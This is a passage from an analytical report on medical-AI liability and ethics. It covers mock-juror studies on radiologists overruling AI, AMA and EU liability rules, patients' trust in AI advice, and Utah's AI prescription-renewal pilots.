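| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | About a third |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

The precise figure in the last row comes from *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), which also gives 78.7% for the chest case when the AI had found the cancer. Axios published the article on 23 November 2026. It reports the results of this 2025 study, not a second experiment.

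The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the information about the AI differed. Some increase in blame is reasonable, because a careful radiologist would look again at whatever the AI flagged. But jurors need to know how often flags are false alarms to judge how much a flag should have worried her.

Suppose software checks 1,000 head scans, 50 of which show a bleed. It flags 45 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 normal scans. A radiologist reviews the 140 flagged scans and overrules the software on 100 of them, correctly in 93 cases. Only the other seven patients can sue her for missing a bleed. Juries therefore see only cases in which the software was right and she was wrong, not the 93 in which she spared a patient needless follow-up.

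Error rates give jurors some of that missing background, and Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the rates. A radiologist on trial could use this defence only if the vendor or hospital had measured the rates and the judge admitted them as evidence.

The same group later tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In a study in *Nature Health*, 282 mock jurors considered the same brain bleed case, and the AI flagged the scan in both versions. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when she read it both before and after, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The second version added both an extra reading and a judgement made before she saw the flag, so the study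 cannot show which of these lowered the percentage.

A hospital could adopt double reading because it looks careful in court, without giving its patients better diagnoses. In Everett's trial, physicians were no more accurate when they committed to an answer before seeing the system's advice.

### Why the findings push clinicians to comply

A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to accept every flag. If she overrules one and is wrong, most jurors may side against her. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." If she accepts the flag and orders another scan that turns out normal, she is unlikely to be sued, and the patient and the insurer pay for the scan.

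Compliance is sometimes good for patients. In the example of 1,000 scans, following up the 100 flags that the radiologist would have overruled finds seven more bleeds but also leads to 93 unnecessary follow-ups. That could be worthwhile for a bleed in the brain, but it may not be for a small spot in the lung, where follow-up might mean putting a needle into the chest. Fear of a lawsuit pushes the radiologist to follow up in both cases.

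A radiologist may also learn to search less carefully when the software finds nothing. Jurors were somewhat easier on a radiologist who missed a bleed when the AI had missed it too, though the difference from the version of the case without AI was small. If she expects agreement with the software to protect her, errors of omission become more likely.

All this is an inference from what mock jurors said. Bernstein fears more "defensive medicine", meaning tests that doctors order mainly to protect themselves, but neither of his group's studies measured what radiologists do. Still, clinicians in earlier interviews already feared that lawyers would use software's advice against them. The FDA's exclusion for reviewable software depends on clinicians being willing to reject advice. A legal penalty for rejecting it would weaken that safeguard even if clinicians had the time and skill to check the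 advice.

### Who wants liability to move

The AMA wants physicians to bear less of the liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that an AMA issue brief released in October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The AMA's reasoning applies the philosophers' control condition to policy. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of the technology's development and use is outside their control.

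In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It wants any hospital, insurer or vendor that requires clinicians to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors that result. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may have no way to verify.

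Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because flaws in opaque software are hard for a hospital to find. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said that health systems and leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and take responsibility for them. He said that, for now, the health system is responsible when something goes wrong.

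AdvaMed, which represents device makers, is asking the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices. It also opposes monitoring requirements that ignore a product's level of risk. These positions affect liability as well as regulation, because monitoring produces the error rates that a patient or doctor might later want to use as evidence in court.

A few proposals would make the AI company itself a health care provider. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model state law that would let a company hold a licence to diagnose and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that under the bill a "provider–patient relationship exists" when such a service treats a patient who relies on it. That would give the patient someone to sue besides a doctor. Idaho and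 Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 but did not pass them. The proposal would do little for Osei, who treats Mrs. Hale herself and uses software only for advice.

An argument against shielding doctors from liability is that an injured patient may have nobody to sue if the vendor's licence also protects the vendor. The AMA's demand that vendors carry insurance would help only if courts also let patients sue them, which is uncertain while judges hesitate to treat software as a product. Lawmakers could avoid this gap by passing the shield together with a right to sue vendors.

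A shield could also protect careless doctors. Doctors who face no liability for accepting bad advice have less reason to read it, and automation bias is already common among those who do face liability. The shield's reach depends largely on the words "as intended". Software escapes device regulation because its developer intends clinicians to review the basis for its advice, so a doctor who accepts a recommendation without reading it has not used the product as intended, and a court could deny her the shield. On that reading, the law would protect Osei, who checked what she could, but not Marsh. Their clicks look the same in the record, however, so both would probably have to argue over whether they had really checked.

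Tanner reports another AMA principle, that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. This is more sensible than a general shield because it holds different parties accountable for different errors. The developer is best placed to find that a sepsis score fails in older women. The hospital should notice that an update has changed the doses its doctors prescribe. Only Osei can learn from Mrs. Hale that her cardiologist stopped the warfarin.

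### Indemnity clauses

Contracts can undo the division of liability that a court or legislature chooses. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses from certain claims. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and holds the vendor 70% and the hospital 30% responsible. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the vendor, it pays its own $300,000 and reimburses the vendor's $700,000. The patient still receives the full sum, but unless a court refuses to enforce the clause, the vendor bears none of the award despite having sold bad software.

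The AMA's October brief targets these clauses, as Bruce notes. Most employed doctors never see them, because the hospital signs the contract.

A large hospital may instead be able to make the vendor indemnify it against claims arising from the software's errors. That seems fairer where the vendor knows the error rate, since it can include the expected cost in its price. A small clinic rarely has the bargaining power to demand this, and a young company can keep such a promise only as far as its assets and insurance allow.

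### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some of the questions that American courts are still working out. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

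An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Patients can rarely prove this alone for complex software, so a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

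The directive also bars a maker from using a contract to exclude its liability to an injured patient, or from paying the patient less because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. A doctor's failure to catch wrong advice would therefore not reduce what the patient could recover from the maker. The maker might then try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law, and indemnity clauses between businesses could still affect that claim. National law also governs malpractice claims against doctors.

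Patients will still find it hard to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a diagnostic program to be right every time. A vendor may argue that its program is safe when a clinician checks the output, as the instructions require. But courts must take account of how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If the vendor can see from its own logs that clinicians accept nearly all of the program's output, their failure to check is foreseeable, and a design that depends on checking may be defective.

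Language models are harder to classify because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product and gives the content of digital files such as e-books as an example. A vendor could argue that a chatbot's answer about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is information, like a page in a textbook. The patient could reply that the product is the software built to produce that answer. National courts will have to choose between these readings, probably with guidance from the EU's Court of Justice.

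## The clinician's place between medical information and the patient

A patient who asks a chatbot about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole may get an answer that no clinician has seen. If she asks a doctor who uses the same software, the doctor may check the answer against her records and change it before passing it on. Whether a clinician reviews the answer first affects what the patient can find out and how easily she can influence the decision.

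### Four positions

The clinician can act as a gatekeeper, an interpreter or an approver, or can be absent. Suppose Mrs. Hale has had three urinary infections in a year. She could take a low-dose antibiotic every day to prevent more, or treat each infection when it comes. A program recommends the daily antibiotic.

As a gatekeeper, Dr. Osei reads the program's recommendation, makes up her own mind and writes the prescription. Mrs. Hale can ask why she needs the drug, but she may never learn that she could have waited or that a program advised her doctor.

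As an interpreter, Osei describes both options, explains what the program predicts for each and asks Mrs. Hale what matters to her. Mrs. Hale can ask how many infections the drug would prevent and whether it would interfere with her warfarin. She might also mention that an antibiotic once made her very ill, which could change the decision.

As an approver, Osei never speaks to Mrs. Hale. Mrs. Hale answers the program's questions, the program drafts the prescription, and Osei signs it along with 40 others. She can question the program or ask for a doctor. Osei could tell her that nothing in the record looked wrong, but knows only what the program collected.

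If the clinician is absent, the program sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy. Mrs. Hale can ask it as many questions as she likes, at any hour. But if she forgets to mention the bad reaction, the pharmacist is the only professional who might catch the problem.

The wider idea of a learned intermediary fits the gatekeeper and the interpreter, since both judge whether the advice suits the particular patient. It fits the approver only if she actually checks the advice. More involvement by a clinician isn't always better for the patient, because a gatekeeper with a three-month waiting list may help the patient less than a program that answers the same day. Lorenzini, Ossa and colleagues suggest in *Artificial intelligence and the doctor-patient relationship* that the relationship may no longer be between two parties, because the software's suggestions shape what both of them decide.

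### Whose values are in the recommendation

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) argues that software can bring back the paternalism that medical ethicists spent decades opposing. Its example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Any ranking of treatments depends on what counts as a good result, such as a longer life or fewer side effects. If developers choose among these goals in advance and the ranking does not show their choice, the patient receives somebody else's priorities as if they were medical facts.

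Mrs. Hale's choice shows how this can happen. Suppose that, among 100 women like her, these are the results after a year:

| | Infections | Bad reactions to antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Daily antibiotic | 80 | 20 |
| Treating each infection | 200 | 5 |

Let *w* be the number of infections that a woman considers as bad as one bad reaction. The daily antibiotic is better for her if 80 + 20*w* is less than 200 + 5*w*, or *w* is less than 8. A woman who thinks a bad reaction is as bad as four infections should take the drug, and one who thinks it is as bad as ten should wait. A program that ranks treatments by infections alone sets *w* to zero, so it could give Mrs. Hale the wrong advice even if it predicted every number in the table correctly.

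One objection is that the program only advises, and the doctor and patient still decide. It comes from a debate that *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits. The objection is strong when Osei acts as an interpreter, because she can ask about the bad reaction and set the ranking aside, but weak when she signs prescriptions from a queue. A second objection is that software with enough data could tailor its advice to each patient. More data would improve the numbers in the table, but a person or program would still have to ask Mrs. Hale in order to find out *w*.

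Doctors impose their values too, often without noticing. A developer could at least display a program's weights and let patients change them. McDougall accepts this and wants developers to make software "value-flexible" so that it responds to each patient's goals. A program that asked every patient how she felt about side effects might do better than a hurried doctor who never asked.

### Advice that nobody can explain

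The second ethical worry would remain even if the software had no hidden values. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, a paper published in 2021, argue roughly as follows:

1. AI will probably come to outperform doctors in accuracy and knowledge.
2. Doctors will then have a professional obligation, other things being equal, to bring their verdicts into line with it.
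3. Much of this AI will be a black box, so doctors will not be able to explain how it reached its advice.
4. Patients need to understand the grounds for a recommendation in order to make an informed choice.
5. Doctors who rely on such AI will therefore be unable to give patients what an informed choice requires.

The usual reply is that doctors often cannot explain their own judgement either. An experienced doctor may sense that a child is seriously ill before she can say why, and the reasons she gives later may not be the ones that led to her judgement. If patients can consent to drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, the fourth step sets too strict a requirement.

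The reply is right about mechanisms, but a patient can test a doctor's advice in other ways. Mrs. Hale can ask Osei whether she would give the same advice to a woman not taking warfarin. Osei may not know where her hunch came from, but she can consider the question and change her mind. A statistical model can also recalculate its output without warfarin, if warfarin was one of its inputs. A language model will answer fluently, but its answer may not describe what produced the advice.

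Gerdes argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation of a model can help supply the explainability that patients and doctors need. This seems right for predictions. If a validated program gives Mrs. Hale a 60% chance of another infection this year, she can use that figure without knowing how the program calculated it, much as she uses a weather forecast. But an opaque recommendation combines the prediction with a value for *w* that she can't see. Bjerring and Busch's argument is therefore strongest against software that gives only a recommendation. Most of it would not apply to a product that gave the likely results of each option and left the patient to weigh them.

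### Whether to tell the patient about the AI

A patient might reasonably want to know that AI advised her doctor so that she can ask for a second opinion. The case against a general duty to disclose this is that doctors consult textbooks, colleagues and calculators without telling patients each time, and patients would soon ignore a notice that came with every prescription.

US consent law mostly requires a doctor to explain a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives. Some states judge the explanation by what a reasonable doctor would disclose, and others by what a reasonable patient would want to know. The law professor Glenn Cohen concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a doctor would generally not be liable for failing to mention that AI had helped form a recommendation.

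Some states have since written specific rules. Since January 2026, Texas law has required health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A California law in force since 2025 requires messages written by generative AI about a patient's health to carry a notice and instructions for reaching a person. But California waives the notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A doctor who glances at 40 drafts and sends them all can therefore remove the warning without adding much of a safeguard.

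A better test would be whether the information could change what the patient asks or chooses. Osei need not mention the dose calculator, because she can explain the dose herself, but she should tell the patient if she is passing on a recommendation she cannot assess. A patient whose doctor only approves the software's output should know that nobody has examined her, which matters more than knowing the brand of software.

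Telling patients that a doctor uses AI may reduce their trust in her. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. When the advertisement mentioned AI, people rated the doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even if she used it only for paperwork. The differences were small, and an advertisement gives a doctor no chance to explain. The mock jurors in the radiology experiments, by contrast, were hardest on a doctor who had rejected AI advice that proved correct. People may therefore think slightly less of a doctor for using AI, but judge her much more harshly if she overrules it and something goes wrong.

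### Patients who consult AI themselves

Patients would have less need of a clinician to interpret medical information if they could tell good answers from bad ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) at MIT tested this ability in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They showed 300 people answers to medical questions, written either by doctors on an online platform or by the language model GPT-3. Physicians had already rated the accuracy of the model's answers as high or low.

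Participants could not reliably tell GPT-3's answers from the doctors'. They rated its accurate answers as more trustworthy and complete than the doctors', and its inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate answers as the doctors', including some that could have harmed them. GPT-3 is a very old model, so the experiment doesn't show how often today's models are wrong. The finding about readers is more likely to still apply, because better models write wrong answers at least as fluently.

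Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) at Oxford studied people's conversations with language models in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios of someone falling ill and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

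| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47.0% | About the same as with a model |

The models could produce the correct answers, but much of that information was lost when people talked with them. Some people left out important symptoms. Others did not pick out the correct suggestion from several wrong ones. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain but got opposite advice, and one was told to lie down in a dark room.

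The MIT result suggests that patients need somebody to check the answer. The Oxford result suggests that they also need help working out which facts matter beforehand and which part of the answer applies to them afterwards. Neither study shows that this helper must be a doctor. The Oxford study tested models from 2024, which seldom asked the questions a doctor would, and newer systems are much better at deciding what to ask next. The participants were also not ill, so they couldn't notice a symptom that the scenario left out. A trial that gave real patients a current model, a clinician or both would better show whether patients still need this helper. Clinicians also accept wrong advice from software, so a patient gains little from a clinician who merely repeats it.

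### Utah's experiment with AI prescribing

Utah is testing a system in which a chatbot, rather than a clinician, can approve prescription renewals. The state can temporarily waive its rules for companies that try out AI, and since January 2026 its residents have been able to renew prescriptions through a chatbot from the company Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient pays $4 and chooses from about 190 medicines. The chatbot checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

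The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces doctors' review of prescription renewals in three phases. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then review only 5–10% of renewals each month. According to Nonalgorithmic, the first two limits apply to each group of medicines. Fortune (2026) reported in January that no doctor was required, but ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July.

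Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October, goes further because its AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Unlike with a renewal, no clinician has already chosen the treatment for that patient. The risk is lower in another respect, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two more new pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans.

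These numbers are small for detecting rare harm. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Finding none in Doctronic's first 250 patients would be compatible with a rate of about one in 83 patients, and finding none in Nolla's first 100 with about one in 33.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's program, which it said it had learned about only after the program was running. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that it would not suspend a program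 in which a doctor still approved every renewal. This reply defended the program's current phase, but the board was mainly worried about later phases.

The early results are hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that a doctor would not have. Many of these disagreements may be trivial. Doctronic rated the reported cases "minor-to-moderate" risk or lower, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. According to State of Utah slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other.

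Later data are less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic, citing an October investigation, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the renewals that the state's reviewers examined, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That is at least about one in 180, the rate if they had examined all 2,317 requests. If doctors checked only 5–10% of renewals, they would probably see one of those 13, and only after the patient had the drug.

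The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to work independently. Automation bias could inflate the rate, and the reviewing doctors work largely from what the AI collected. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A reviewer missing the same data would agree with the AI and be wrong too. The state has since listed better links to health records among its changes to the pilot.

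The strongest defence of the pilot is that clinicians often did little as intermediaries before it. Doctronic's proposal says that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A chatbot that asks about side effects every time may be more thorough. The pilot may also keep patients in rural Utah from running out of their medicine. To test this defence, the state would have to compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, and count missed doses, bad reactions and illnesses found late. About three months into the pilot, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

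Under the agreement, Utah will not discipline a clinician merely for being the "named prescriber" on renewals that rely on the AI, provided the clinician does not deal directly with the patient. In the last phase, a renewal could carry the name of a doctor who has never seen the request. A patient who read that name on the label would reasonably assume that an intermediary had assessed the drug on her behalf.

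Patients who renew prescriptions through Doctronic's AI chatbot have some protections. Before the chatbot discusses a prescription, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where to complain. Patients can ask for a human at any point, and pharmacists are told that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor. But Doctronic's agreement with Utah excuses it from the usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. According to Nonalgorithmic, the terms of service also deny that there is a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require arbitration. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the law professor Michelle Mello considers most of the 190 medicines covered low risk but warns of "scope creep". Utah has already let another company renew prescriptions for some psychiatric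 drugs.

### Doctor or device

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But when a program sends an order straight to a pharmacy, no professional reviews its reasoning, so on an ordinary reading it is a device. ABC News reports that some experts think Doctronic has entered the FDA's jurisdiction, and that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

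Software that replaces Osei needs outside testing more than software she can check, yet it operates under a state contract that explicitly does not endorse it. General chatbots raise a related problem, because a maker can argue that its chatbot is not a medical device since the maker does not intend it to diagnose anyone, even though the maker knows that many people ask it about their symptoms.

### Could AI be the learned intermediary?

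If AI were allowed to prescribe drugs, a drug company could argue that it had met its duty to warn by warning the AI. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill does not mention the learned intermediary rule, but it would soon raise the question of whether warning the AI is enough.

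AI does well on some of the rule's premises. It can draw on the label of every drug on its list, will not leave a warning letter unread, and can explain a side effect in the patient's own language at any hour. It is worse at judging whether a drug suits a particular patient, because it may lack her test results and cannot examine her. The Oxford experiment also suggests that an available explanation may not reach the patient.

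The rule also assumes that the intermediary is independent of the drug's maker and liable for its own mistakes. Practice Fusion's opioid alert shows that a drug company can buy influence over software, and one payment could then affect every prescription the software writes. Drug companies pay doctors too, but they have to influence each doctor separately. A patient can also sue a doctor who ignores a warning. If a court treated Doctronic's AI as the intermediary and enforced terms of service that limit the patient's claims, the drug company would have met its duty to warn, and the patient might recover very little from anyone else.

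A court could instead follow *Davis*, the polio vaccine case, and require the drug company to warn the patient directly because no clinician had weighed the risk for her. That is the better rule for now because it would give her information she would otherwise lack, though a long list of side effects is a poor substitute for someone who knows which of them matter to her. The case for treating AI as an intermediary would be much stronger if its operator had to keep her records, disclose payments from drug companies, carry insurance and accept the same liability as a prescriber.
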